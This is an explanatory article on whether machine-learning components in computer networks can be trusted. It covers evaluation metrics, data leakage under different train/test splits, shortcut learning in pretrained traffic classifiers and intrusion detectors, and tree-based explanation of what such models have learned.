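# Can machine learning in computer networks be trusted? Accuracy, robustness and adversarial evaluation

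## Learned components in networks and what it means to trust them

Machine learning in computer networks uses models trained on data to make decisions that engineers used to write as rules, such as what kind of traffic a connection carries, whether it is an attack, how fast to send, and which path to take. A part of a network system that makes decisions this way is called a learned component. *Two Decades of AI4NETS* (Casas, 2020) traced the idea to the late 1990s and found a wide gap between the volume of research and the few systems that operators ran. Some learned components now handle a great deal of traffic. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, uses a model to score every request that crosses its network for signs of automation (Cloudflare, 2025).

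Published models often score above 95 per cent in tests. Whether such a score justifies letting a model run part of a network depends on what the model does there and what the test measured.

### Five jobs

Data crosses a network in packets, and a flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. Traffic classification means identifying the application or kind of service behind a flow. Encryption hides the content, so a classifier has to rely on what is still visible, such as the packets' size, direction and timing. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) uses two collections of traffic. In one of them, each record holds these three features for a flow's first thirty packets, and the output is one of eighteen service categories. Operators want the label because services need different things from the network; *Privacy-Aware 5G Traffic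 Classification* (2026) gives resource management and users' quality of experience as the reasons. A typical decision would be to put a video call in the low-delay queue. If the classifier mistakes the call for a file download, the people on the call hear gaps and probably blame their own connection.

An intrusion detector works from similar measurements, but its output is "normal" or "attack", sometimes with the type of attack. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) explains that anomaly-based detectors can catch new attacks because they flag departures from normal traffic. In *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum*, Usama, Qadir and colleagues (2019) built a detector to separate normal traffic from denial of service, in which an attacker tries to make a server unreachable. The decision is whether to block an address or alert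 an analyst. A missed attack hurts the owner of the machines and the people whose data they hold, while a false alarm can lock out a legitimate customer.

A congestion controller runs in the sender, where it cannot directly measure how much capacity is free along the path. It infers this from signals such as lost packets and the round-trip time, the delay between sending a packet and receiving a reply, then sets the congestion window, which caps the data in flight. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes both hand-written designs, such as Cubic, which treats packet loss as the main sign of congestion, and learned ones, such as Aurora, in which a neural network uses recent latency, throughput and loss to adjust the sending rate. If the round-trip time rises from 40 to 70 milliseconds, for example, the controller must determine whether to slow down. If it slows too readily, its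 own user loses speed. If it does not slow enough, a queue builds up at the shared link and delays other users, who did not choose the algorithm.

Streaming services cut a video into segments and encode each one at a fixed set of bitrates and resolutions, called a bitrate ladder. *DQ-Ladder* (Farahani, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard description. The player chooses a version of each coming segment, usually based on recent download speeds and how many seconds of video are already in its buffer. If the buffer holds six seconds and the signal is fading, the player can request the sharp version and risk a freeze, or request a blurry one that will arrive in time. A bad choice mostly harms one viewer, so mistakes are less serious here than in the other four jobs.

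Traffic engineering leaves the least room for error. The operator of a large network decides how to split traffic over its paths, given the link capacities and the traffic matrix, a table of how much each source wants to send to each destination. The operator might send 70 per cent of the Frankfurt–Madrid traffic through Paris and 30 per cent through Milan. These ratios have to be fixed before the demand arrives, which *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023) treats as the central difficulty. Suppose each path can carry 10 units. A demand of 12 then fits, with 8.4 units through Paris and 3.6 through Milan. A demand of 16 sends 11.2 through Paris, 1.2 more than the path can carry, while the Milan path is about half empty. An even split would have carried everything. The usual remedy is to predict the demand and compute the best ratios for the prediction. *A Deep Learning Perspective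 on Network Routing* instead trains a model to compute the ratios directly from past demands.

Overflow on a shared link affects many customers at once, and hand-written rules cause it too. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) cites an analysis which found that a rule in Microsoft's wide-area network could underperform by 30 per cent. Microsoft would then have to build that much spare capacity, or drop or delay the traffic.

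### How engineers train and score the models

For classification and intrusion detection, engineers usually train a model on labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The labels may be unreliable, since nobody can tell what an encrypted flow is by looking at it. The publishers of the eighteen-category collection took each label from the name of the server that the client asked for. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a model's score on that collection therefore measures how well its outputs agree with a naming rule.

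Nobody knows the right sending rate at each moment, so labels of this sort do not exist for it, and designers use reinforcement learning instead. The model acts, usually in an emulated network, receives a number called the reward after each step, and gradually learns to choose actions that increase it. The designer chooses the reward, and if it measures only throughput, the controller is not trained to keep queues short. *SABR* (2025), a system for choosing video quality, combines the two methods by first imitating example behaviour and then continuing with reinforcement learning.

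Engineers hold back part of the data to test the trained model. *LMTE* (2026), which uses a language model for traffic engineering, splits its data 7:1:2 into sets for training, validation (checks made during development) and final testing. Performance on the final test set is called held-out accuracy. For a congestion controller, the equivalent is to replay a set of recorded network conditions in an emulator and measure how much of the bandwidth the controller used and how long packets queued. Held-out scoring reveals when a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal a flaw that runs through the whole dataset, because the held-out part has the same flaw.

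Plain accuracy is also a weak measure when some classes are rare. For example, 10,000 flows might consist of 9,000 of web browsing, 950 of video and 50 attacks. Model A labels all the browsing and video correctly but labels every attack as web. Model B detects 40 of the 50 attacks and labels the other ten as web, but it also raises 60 false alarms on web flows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
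| Plain accuracy | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| F1, web | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| F1, video | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| F1, attack | 0 | 0.533 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.666 | 0.843 |

The precision P of a class is the share of the flows the model put in that class that belong there, and its recall R is the share of the flows belonging to the class that the model found. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P+R). For attacks, model B has a precision of 40/100 and a recall of 40/50, which gives an F1 score of 0.533. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all classes, each with equal weight. The model that misses every attack has the higher accuracy but a clearly lower macro-F1.

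Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of traffic in the test. If model B ran at the same error rates on a network with ten million flows a day, of which 1,000 were attacks, it would catch 800 attacks and raise about 60,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 76 would be real. Casas lists the imbalance of network data and the high cost of errors among the reasons why operators hesitate to use machine learning, and in this example the two compound each other. Test collections can hide the problem. Sharma and colleagues drew equal numbers of flows from each of the eighteen categories, which is reasonable for comparing methods but unlike the traffic on any real link.

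### Four questions inside "does it work?"

A held-out score measures how well a model performs on data from the same collection as its training data. People often read it as also measuring three other things: how well the model performs under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data; how badly it can perform on an admissible input, meaning any input that the tester accepts as valid and realistic enough; and how well it performs against a person who studies it and adapts.

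The answers can lie far apart. The figures below are invented, and all describe one intrusion detector.

| Question | Test | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 1,000 attack flows from the training collection, kept back | 99% |
| Distribution shift | 1,000 attack flows from another company, a year later | 82% |
| Worst admissible input | The kept-back flows again, but a search program may pad or delay packets within set limits; a flow counts as caught only if every variant the program tries is caught | 31% |
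| Adaptive person | A hired team with one month and 200 tries, whose attacks must still work | 54% |

The hired team did less damage than the search program because it had few tries and had to keep its attack working. A different team might ignore padding, route the attack through a cloud service that the detector never inspects, and get all of its traffic through undetected. Attackers don't have to stay within the limits on admissible inputs that constrain the tester's program.

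Usama and colleagues traced the security weakness of learned models to two unstated assumptions. The first is that the data in use resemble the training data, which can fail when a model is moved to another company's network. The second is that nobody has crafted the data to cause errors, which fails when there is an attacker.

Measurements show gaps of this size. In *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026) trained LMTE until it exceeded 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out traffic matrices, then ran a program that searched for matrices on which it performed poorly. When no single demand and no total demand could exceed the largest in the training data, the program found a matrix on which LMTE carried less traffic than the best possible routing, by 15.4 per cent of the network's total link capacity. Without those limits, the shortfall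 was 57.5 per cent. The model was the same both times, so the shortfall nearly quadrupled solely because the definition of an admissible matrix changed. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the tester states that definition.

Held-out accuracy also does not reliably rank models by robustness. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) compared several detectors before and after their input values were changed very slightly in ways calculated to cause errors. The most accurate detector, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), fell from 99.98 per cent accuracy to about 27 per cent, while a neural network kept an accuracy of 95.48 per cent. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the random forest, despite its fragility to these changes. Whether an attacker could send real packets with the altered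 values is a separate question.

How an engineer should handle a worst case also depends on where it comes from. For a congestion controller, a natural worst case might be a phone on a train entering a tunnel. The engineer can measure how often this happens and weigh it against the controller's gains elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues built a program that searches for worst cases by varying the bandwidth while the controller reacts and learning which variations reduce performance most. *AdvNet* (2026) guides a similar search by the performance gap, the difference between the performance of a reference and that of the tested system. A pattern found this way proves that a weakness exists, but not that it will ever appear in use. Nor is it a reason to prefer the older algorithms unless they go through the same search. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the learned controllers generally lost less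 performance than the hand-written ones.

When an attacker can cause the worst case, its past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency, because attackers can exploit a useful weakness as often as they choose. Usama and colleagues stress that the defender has to protect everything all the time, while the attacker needs only one opening. Ordinary applications can also act as adversaries. Casas notes that they disguise their traffic to escape monitoring and the operator's traffic policies.

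### Trust as handing over control

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) adopts an existing definition of trust that suits this setting, in which a user trusts a model when the user is "comfortable with relinquishing control to the model". Trust in this sense depends on what the model is allowed to do, so an operator may be happy to read a model's suggestions but not trust it to block customers.

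People can trust a learned model too much or too little. *AI/ML for Network Security* concentrates on underspecification, which arises when training allows many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in use. One demonstrated flaw of this kind is enough to show that a model does not deserve trust, but a search that finds none does not show that it does. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), which draws on experience with cloud networks, addresses the opposite problem. It ranks lack of trust as the hardest barrier to giving AI systems authority, even where they outperform human operators, and criticises organisations for focusing on the worst possible failure instead of the expected value. It proposes starting with frequent, low-risk incidents. Both the criticism and the remedy are reasonable where errors are small and easy to undo, but in much of a network errors can be large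 or hard to undo.

On 13 November 2026, a fault in the US Federal Aviation Administration's telecommunications network stopped departures across the country. More than 12,000 flights were cancelled that day, and the disruption reached more than half of the 22 centres that mainly handle high-altitude traffic (Scribner, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The agency's head told Congress that the preliminary cause was the bad installation of one new router, which could not configure itself properly and set off a flood of data (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). Neither account mentions a learned component, but the case is relevant because a network spread one local fault to people who had no connection with it.

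Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 was caused by a faulty input file for a learned model, not by a wrong prediction. The model, which scores requests, depends on a file listing its input features. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate rows. The software normally used about 60 features and crashed when the file exceeded its limit of 200. Core traffic was largely restored after about three hours. An older version of the software didn't crash but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away real visitors. No accuracy test of the model could have caught the fault. The frequent automatic updates that let Cloudflare respond quickly to new bots also spread the bad file quickly.

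Automatic decisions can also go wrong in combination. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) give the example of one controller that raises resource use to improve throughput while another cuts resources to save energy. The service may get worse even though each controller works as intended.

An operator deciding whether to hand over control can start with checks that take little effort and put no users at risk. The first is to examine the reported accuracy, especially how the testers split the data. Sharma and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.992 when flows from one recording could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.567 with the same model and code when they could not. The operator can then inspect what the model relies on, search for the inputs it handles worst, and test it against attacks if someone could gain from fooling it. For some models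 and some precisely stated properties, a proof can cover every input in a defined set, which a search cannot do. It is reasonable to try the component on a share of live traffic only after these checks, and then to run it with limits on its actions and a simpler algorithm that takes over when the learned one looks unreliable.

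## Checking a reported accuracy: how the data are split

Suppose engineers make ten recordings of network traffic, split them into thousands of flows and assign the flows at random to training and test sets. Almost every test flow then comes from a recording that also supplied training flows, so a model can score well by recognising the recording. This does not help with an operator's live traffic, which comes from none of the ten recordings. Researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that the training data contain information about the test data that the model would not have in use.

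Leakage is easiest to see with single packets. TCP, the protocol behind much web traffic, numbers the bytes it sends and starts each connection at a random number. If a visit to a bank's website starts at 2,914,000,000, its packets carry numbers such as 2,914,001,460 and 2,914,002,920. If the first of these packets is in the training set with the label "bank" and the second is in the test set, a model can label the second correctly because the numbers are close, even if it has learned nothing about what banking traffic looks like.

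Keeping larger units together closes some of these routes and leaves others open.

| Unit kept on one side of the split | What training and test data can still share |
|---|---|
| Packet | The connection itself, with its addresses, ports, sequence numbers and timestamps |
| Flow | The recording, the device, the hour, the server |
| Capture session (one recording, or one day) | Servers, devices, the network where the recordings took place |
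| Time period (train on early data, test on late) | Clients and servers active in both periods |
| Client | Servers, network conditions on the day |
| Server | Clients, recordings, network conditions |

Splitting the data by time matches how an operator trains on the past and predicts the future, but it can still leak information from the test data into the detector. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, lists several ways this happens, including scaling the features with statistics from the whole dataset and setting the alarm threshold on the test data. Overlapping windows are another. If a detector reads twenty flows at a time and moves forward one flow per step, neighbouring windows share nineteen flows, and some windows contain both training and test flows. *ST-GAT* (2026) avoids this by moving forward twenty flows at a time, and it fits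 its scaling and feature selection on the training data only.

### One model under five splits

The earlier scores of 0.992 and 0.567 come from the 5G Traffic collection, which has 75 recordings from a commercial 5G network, each containing just one of fifteen applications. Sharma and colleagues cut the recordings into 164,348 flows and trained a neural network to assign them to six kinds of service. They repeated the experiment on CESNET-QUIC22, the eighteen-category collection mentioned earlier, which covers four weeks of traffic from a national research backbone. In that collection, a "session" means a day. The neural network's inputs were packet sizes, directions and timing, plus summary figures for the flow, but no addresses or names.

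| Split | Macro-F1, 5G Traffic | Macro-F1, CESNET-QUIC22 |
|---|---|---|
| Random flows | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| Sessions kept apart | 0.567 | 0.780 |
| Early flows for training, late for testing | 0.433 | 0.781 |
| Clients kept apart | not reported | 0.779 |
| Servers kept apart | 0.637 | 0.588 |

(The paper's text gives 0.391 for the time split on 5G Traffic, where its table has 0.433.)

In 5G Traffic, the recording almost determines the label. The score of AppScanner, a statistical method from 2016, also fell, from 0.996 to 0.640, so the problem is not limited to one architecture. In the backbone data, flows from the same day were no more alike than flows from different days, and separating the days made no difference. Sharma and colleagues expected clients to matter there, because a third of the client addresses appear on more than one day, but only new servers lowered the score. Keeping sessions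 apart, which is current good practice, would not have controlled for this effect.

Two collections, both from 2022, show that the right split differs between datasets, but they are too few to establish which split suits which kind of dataset. The session split on 5G Traffic is also harsher than its name suggests, because several applications have only one or two recordings and so can fall entirely on one side of the split. In one partition, Zepeto was the only "metaverse" app in the training set, all of Roblox was in the test set, and six of the fifteen applications had no test flows. The drop of 0.425 therefore combines the effects of new recordings and new applications, which nobody has separated.

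On the same split, gradient-boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before) scored 0.849 using thirteen summary statistics per flow, so 0.567 is not the best that the data allow. Under the random split, the neural network and AppScanner both scored above 0.99, which left hardly any room to tell good methods from bad ones.

### Probing the identifiers first

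Sharma and colleagues propose a way to choose the split before training the real model. It takes seconds:

1. List every identifier in the dataset, such as the server address, the port, the server name and the capture file, including those the model will never see.
2. For each candidate split, train a small decision tree on one identifier alone and score it on the test part.
3. Compare each score with the floor, which is what a program gets by always guessing the most common class (0.056 on 5G Traffic).
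4. Adopt the split under which every identifier falls towards the floor, and publish the probe scores next to the result.

When 5G Traffic was split randomly by flow, a decision tree trained only on the server address scored 0.999, and one trained only on the capture identifier scored 0.983. Either would have looked like an excellent traffic classifier. When sessions were kept apart, the capture identifier scored zero, necessarily, because no test capture appears in the training data. The results for the other identifiers are more informative. Under the same split, the server address still scored 0.765 and the port 0.598. On CESNET-QUIC22, holding out servers reduced the score for the address from 0.772 to 0.026, but the server name still scored 0.791.

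So neither collection has a split that passes the rule as written. Sharma and colleagues also state that a dataset cannot support the claim made from it if no split collapses the probes. Read strictly, this would rule out both of their datasets, but they still choose the session or time split for the first and the server split for the second. The probes seem more useful for ranking splits than for deciding whether a split is acceptable.

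A high probe score also shows only that a shortcut exists, not that the model uses it. Some shortcuts are legitimate. If an operator trains on its own traffic and its users visit the same servers every week, the model can fairly use what it has learned about those servers. On the backbone, the 0.78 figure applies when most servers appeared in the training data, and the 0.588 figure applies to traffic to servers that did not. Which figure is more relevant to an operator depends on how much of its traffic goes to new servers.

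One probe tests how well the server name alone predicts the labels, which in CESNET-QUIC22 are derived from that name. A tree given only the server name scored 0.967 under every split except the one by server. Sharma and colleagues call this score the labelling ceiling, because scores on this dataset measure only agreement with the naming rule. The true ceiling may be higher, since a small tree may not reproduce a naming rule perfectly even when the rule has no exceptions.

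### Models pretrained on traffic

Many recent classifiers train in the same way as language models. A model first trains on unlabelled traffic, typically by predicting hidden bytes, and then on a smaller labelled set. Their published accuracies reach 98 per cent.

Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, retested five of these models. In TLS-120, the hardest of their six tasks, the model sees one packet from an encrypted connection and must identify which of 120 websites it belongs to. They compared a random split of packets, used in most earlier work on packet classification, with a split that keeps all packets from a flow in the same set.

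| Model | Accuracy, packets split at random | Accuracy, flows kept together |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% |

The order changes as well as the level. ET-BERT ties for second place in the first column and comes last in the second.

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues kept the random packet split and replaced the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in ET-BERT's test packets with random values. Accuracy fell from 97.4 to 19.5 per cent. When they did the same to the training packets, so that the model could look for other patterns, it reached 52.2 per cent. They also trained the model from random weights instead of pretrained ones, and it still reached 97.1 per cent, so pretraining on months of unlabelled traffic had contributed almost nothing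 to the original score.

Some of the fall in the table may have another cause. For the flow split, Zhao and colleagues reduced every class in the training set to the size of the smallest, but for the packet split they divided the data 8:1:1 without this reduction. Identifying a website from a single packet is also very hard. When the models were given whole flows, and no flow was divided between the training and test data, netFound reached 90.8 per cent and ET-BERT 55.3 per cent.

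Simple methods did better on single packets. A random forest using hand-picked header fields scored a macro-F1 of 78.0 per cent with flows kept together, and 39.4 per cent when the IP addresses were removed. Splitting by flow stops a model from recognising connections, but the model can still recognise servers by their IP addresses.

Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, had examined the same weakness by altering the input. Using ten classes from each of two datasets of modern encrypted traffic, they ran 348 experiments on ET-BERT and YaTC, hiding or randomising part of the packet and retraining the model each time. With everything visible, ET-BERT averaged an accuracy of 0.96 and YaTC 0.90. Randomising hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports lowered these averages to 0.51 and 0.62.

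They also tested a common idea in this literature, that a model can find patterns in the encrypted content itself. Given only the encrypted bytes, ET-BERT scored 0.12, barely above the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten classes. YaTC scored 0.30, but it improved to 0.39 when the researchers overwrote every encrypted byte with the same value, leaving only the length, so the content had been noise.

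Earlier papers found patterns in "encrypted" traffic partly because much of it was plain text. Wickramasinghe and colleagues checked the standard datasets and classed 98.9 per cent of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016 and 94.7 per cent in USTC-TFC2016 as unencrypted. These are shares of sessions, not of data volume, so a brief name lookup counts as much as an hour-long call. The check looks for protocols such as TLS and QUIC, so it may miss other kinds of encryption. Still, when Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) removed the plaintext from the older ISCX recordings in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, only 966 independent VPN flows were left.

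### What the latest re-evaluations add

Keeping flows together has become more common since, but scores can still depend heavily on how whole flows are divided. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (October 2026) compared a random split of whole flows with one that also keeps all flows from the same initiator, the machine that opened the connection, on the same side of the split. With the second split, YaTC's macro-F1 fell from 78.3 to 23.2 per cent on ISCXVPN2016 and from 99.1 to 75.2 per cent on USTC-TFC2016.

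They then varied the leak by raising the share of source addresses that occur in both training and test data from none to all. Accuracy rose by 32 to 33 points for both ET-BERT and a simple linear classifier. After they masked the addresses and ports, the same change raised accuracy by about 8 points, presumably because other features still identify the machine.

Yu and colleagues also found that removing information only from the test data can exaggerate how much a model depends on it. Zeroing the IP addresses only in the USTC-TFC2016 test data lowered the accuracy of YaTC and NetMamba by 11 to 13 points, but both returned to about 99.4 per cent after retraining on zeroed data. The drop came from the unfamiliar input, and the models could do without the addresses. On the 120-website data, ET-BERT fell from 82.4 to 4.3 per cent and recovered only to 35.3 after retraining. Unfamiliar input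 also explains the gap between Zhao and colleagues' 19.5 and 52.2 per cent, so the second figure is the fairer measure of what the model can do without sequence numbers.

Two studies suggest that models can learn more from encrypted traffic than the low scores indicate. Liu and colleagues kept flows together and found that leaving addresses and ports in the input was enough to raise ET-BERT from 60.0 to 85.2 per cent macro-F1 on the 120 websites. They then masked these fields and adapted the pretraining to the structure of protocol headers. Their best model beat simple classifiers by 6 to 31 points across four tasks. It relied mostly on the first packet, which still carries readable set-up information from the server. Scrambling that packet's content cut accuracy from 90.4 to 61.1 per cent, while scrambling the other four packets barely changed it.

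In *ProtoTab*, Huang, Li and Yang (2026) removed addresses, server names, random fields and content, and arranged the rest in a table with one row per packet and one column per header field. On 41 websites, gradient-boosted trees reached a macro-F1 of 71.2 per cent and their own model reached 89.3 per cent. The best model that read the same information as a string of bytes reached 62.6 per cent. So part of the sharp drop in scores after leakage control came from presenting the data poorly. However, their folds only keep flows separate, so traffic from the same server or recording can appear in both the training and test data. Given Yu and colleagues' results, it would be useful to repeat the test with servers and recordings kept separate too.

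Practice changes slowly. In *NetCoFi* (2026), Ma, Yu and colleagues tested a new classifier on six datasets but kept training and test captures separate for only one. Yu also led *Shortcut in Generalization*.

### Intrusion data: staged attacks and wrong labels

Intrusion detection has the same problem with splits. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a decision tree with a reported test accuracy of 100 per cent under a random split. Leakage does not always show in the headline score. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a detector trained on traffic from internet-connected devices under two splits, one that keeps recordings apart and one that assigns flows at random. The random split raised the share of attacks caught from 80.6 to 93.5 per cent, but macro-F1 barely changed,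 from 88.4 to 88.0, so comparing macro-F1 alone would have hidden the effect of the split.

The same study found a shortcut that separating the recordings cannot remove. When the detector's inputs included calendar timestamps, it scored above 99 per cent under both splits, because the date alone was enough to identify the attacks. Researchers stage the attacks in these datasets at set times, which also complicates splits by time. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes work by Biswas on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, in which performance collapsed under a chronological split. Biswas traced the collapse to kinds of attack that were missing from the training period, not to gradual change in the known kinds. Such a split is a useful test of how a detector handles new attacks, but a poor estimate of how fast its performance declines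 over time.

Splitting the data correctly does not fix wrong labels. CIC-IDS2017, one of the most used intrusion datasets, contains normal traffic and fourteen types of attack, recorded on a test network over five days in July 2017. Its makers published the raw packets and a table of flows computed with a program called CICFlowMeter. Most researchers want the table, but it has errors. According to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025), these include badly extracted features, a misunderstanding of how TCP works, inaccurate labels and corrupted attack samples. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) also reports duplicated and miscalculated features and wrongly detected protocols.

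The raw packets do not contain the faults in the first list, which suggests that CICFlowMeter introduced them. Researchers could therefore repair or rewrite the program and run it again on the same packets, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) names two datasets produced this way, Improved CIC-IDS2017 and LYCOS-IDS2017. But *Flow Exporter Impact* also mentions errors in how the dataset's makers simulated the attacks, which processing the packets again cannot correct.

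*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) credits Lanvin and colleagues with showing that the errors substantially change reported detection performance. Older scores on the original table are therefore not comparable with scores on a corrected one. Some classes are also very small after cleaning. The same paper started from corrected data, removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, and was left with 1,432,904 normal flows and 104 web attacks. Its test set held 32 of these attacks, so one more miss lowers the detection rate by about three percentage points. It left out two other attack types, which had 36 and 11 flows. The dataset's name also doesn't fully identify the data used, since *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found papers that used different class counts or dropped whole classes under the same name.

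### Reading an accuracy claim

- Find out what the testers kept together. If a paper says only "random 80/20 split", assume that flows from one recording are on both sides.
- Ask what will be new in use, such as servers, devices, months or kinds of attack, and whether the test held that out.
- Look for the scores of single identifiers under the same split. If they are missing and the data are public, compute them.
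- Check that scaling, feature selection and thresholds used the training data only, and that no window crosses the boundary.
- Find out who or what assigned the labels, and which version of the dataset the testers used.
- Compare the model with boosted trees on a few simple features, on the identical split.
- Look up the number of test examples in the rarest class that matters, with its precision and recall.
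- If the testers hid a field to prove that the model does not need it, or that it does, check whether they retrained the model afterwards.

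## Finding out what a model has learned

Even a careful split between training and test data doesn't remove a quirk that runs through the whole dataset. If all the attacks in a dataset came from outside a building and all the normal traffic came from inside, training can produce one model that recognises attacks by their behaviour and another that recognises them by their origin, both with the same held-out score. This problem is called underspecification, and the difference between the models shows only when the data change. Jacobs and colleagues look for three signs of it, all of which can come from a single fault. The model may use a shortcut, so that a few features unrelated to the task determine most of its decisions. It may depend on spurious correlations, which are coincidental links between features and labels. Engineers can suspect these when they delete the most important features,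 retrain the model and get almost the same score, because the model may now be using other coincidences. Or the model may fail on out-of-distribution data, such as a realistic variant of an attack that the training data do not contain.

### Copying the model with a decision tree

Nobody can read a neural network's rules off its thousands of internal numbers. A small decision tree is readable, because it is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Jacobs and colleagues built a program called Trustee that trains a tree to copy a model's outputs. It needs a dataset, normally the training data, and a way to get the model's output for any example. With the suggested settings, it works as follows:

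1. Run the model on the whole dataset and use its outputs as the labels, in place of the true ones.
2. Draw 30 per cent of the examples at random, train a tree on part of them and compare the tree with the model on the rest.
3. Put extra copies of the examples on which they disagree into the dataset, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keep the tree that matches the model best.
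5. Prune that tree to the ten branches that classify the most examples.
6. Go through steps 2 to 5 ten times and keep the pruned tree that agrees most with the other nine.

Fidelity is how closely the tree's outputs match the model's. For a classifier, Trustee measures it as an F1 score that treats the model's outputs as the correct labels. A high-fidelity tree therefore also reproduces the model's mistakes. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 flows correctly and the tree matches the model on 990, the tree labels between 890 and 910 correctly.

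The last step is there because different random samples give different trees. When Jacobs and colleagues left it out and ran the program fifty times on one detector, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80 per cent of inputs. The full tree for the same detector had 899 nodes, too many for anyone to read. Pruning makes it readable but removes rules that apply to few flows, and in intrusion detection those rare flows may be the important ones.

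An expert then has to work out what each question in the tree refers to, judge whether it makes sense for the task, and test any suspicion on altered or new data. A tree that needs only two or three features is suspicious, but the task may also be easy enough not to need machine learning.

### Three detectors with excellent scores

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models whose code and data were available. Three of them illustrate the range of possible problems.

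| Detector | F1 on the original data | What changed | F1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN traffic | 0.955 | Random values in the first 128 bytes of each input | 0.398 |
| Heartbleed attacks | 1.000 | The attacker closes the connection after each theft | 0 |
| Several attack types (nPrintML) | 0.999 | Traffic from a university campus | 0.282 |

A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. The VPN detector is a neural network that reads 784 bytes of a recorded session, and its published precision and recall were at least 99.9 per cent. A decision tree that tested just three of those bytes, none of them related to VPNs, reproduced all the detector's decisions. The detector's score came largely from a difference in file format. The ordinary recordings all included Ethernet headers, which carry the hardware addresses of the machines on a local network, while about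 90 per cent of the VPN recordings did not. Without that header, the bytes after it move to earlier positions. Byte 49 therefore held the protocol number, either 6 or 17, in most VPN sessions and part of a network card's address in the others. Testing whether byte 49 was at most 17 separated nearly all the sessions.

Heartbleed is a flaw in encryption software that lets an attacker request more data than a server should return and receive pieces of its memory. The Heartbleed detector was a random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017, and its test set held as few as three examples of this attack. The first split in the tree used the size of the largest packet sent by the server, and it picked out every Heartbleed flow. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total waiting time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacker in the recordings never closed the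 connection between messages. They then ran 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection once the server had leaked its data, and the forest detected none of them.

nPrintML takes 4,480 inputs, one for each header bit in a flow's first five packets. Its tree relied on the time to live (TTL), a counter that starts at a value chosen by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each router. In CIC-IDS2017, the attackers' machines were outside the network and the ordinary users' machines were inside, so the TTL gave them away. Jacobs and colleagues removed these bits and other prominent ones, retraining as they went, until only some optional settings in the TCP header were left. The F1 score was still 0.990. With thousands of inputs and only a few staged attacks, the model could nearly always find another coincidence.

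The campus data came from twelve hours of traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), with about 1,340 flows each of normal traffic, denial of service and port scans, which are searches for open services. nPrintML recognised no denial of service and scored 0.130 on port scans. Most scans in its training data had only one packet, so a missing second packet was enough to identify them, but most scans on the campus had two. The labels came from Suricata, a detector with hand-written rules, and "normal" meant only that Suricata had raised no alert. The 0.282 score thus measures agreement with Suricata, and it combines the effects of a new network and new forms of attack. But a few wrong labels could not explain a score of zero for denial of service.

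Trustee also works on models that output a number, such as Kitsune, which scores how unusual traffic looks. In one test with Mirai, malicious software that takes over devices such as cameras, Trustee's tree showed that Kitsune's scores depended mainly on the volume of packets. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the infected devices' packets, the attack's scores fell into the normal range. The change also produced some high scores for innocent traffic, for reasons they could not establish. They do not conclude that Kitsune is useless against other attacks.

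### What a faithful tree can leave out

The VPN case also exposed a weakness in the method. Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble those in ordinary traffic. According to the tree, this should have made the detector misclassify every VPN session, but the detector's F1 score stayed at 0.955.

A missing header shifts many bytes, so dozens of them contain the same information. A tree needs only one or two of these bytes, while the network may combine many. Both give the same outputs on the original data, so a fidelity of 1.00 cannot show whether they use the same bytes. The bytes the tree used were in the right part of the input. Altering bytes 32 to 63 lowered the score to 0.856, and altering bytes 0 to 63 lowered it to 0.734, but it took altering the first 128 bytes to lower it to 0.398.

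The Heartbleed tree has a similar gap, because it matched the forest on the old data but not on the new attacks. The new attacks triggered replies about as large as the old ones did, so the tree's first rule would have caught them, but the forest missed them all.

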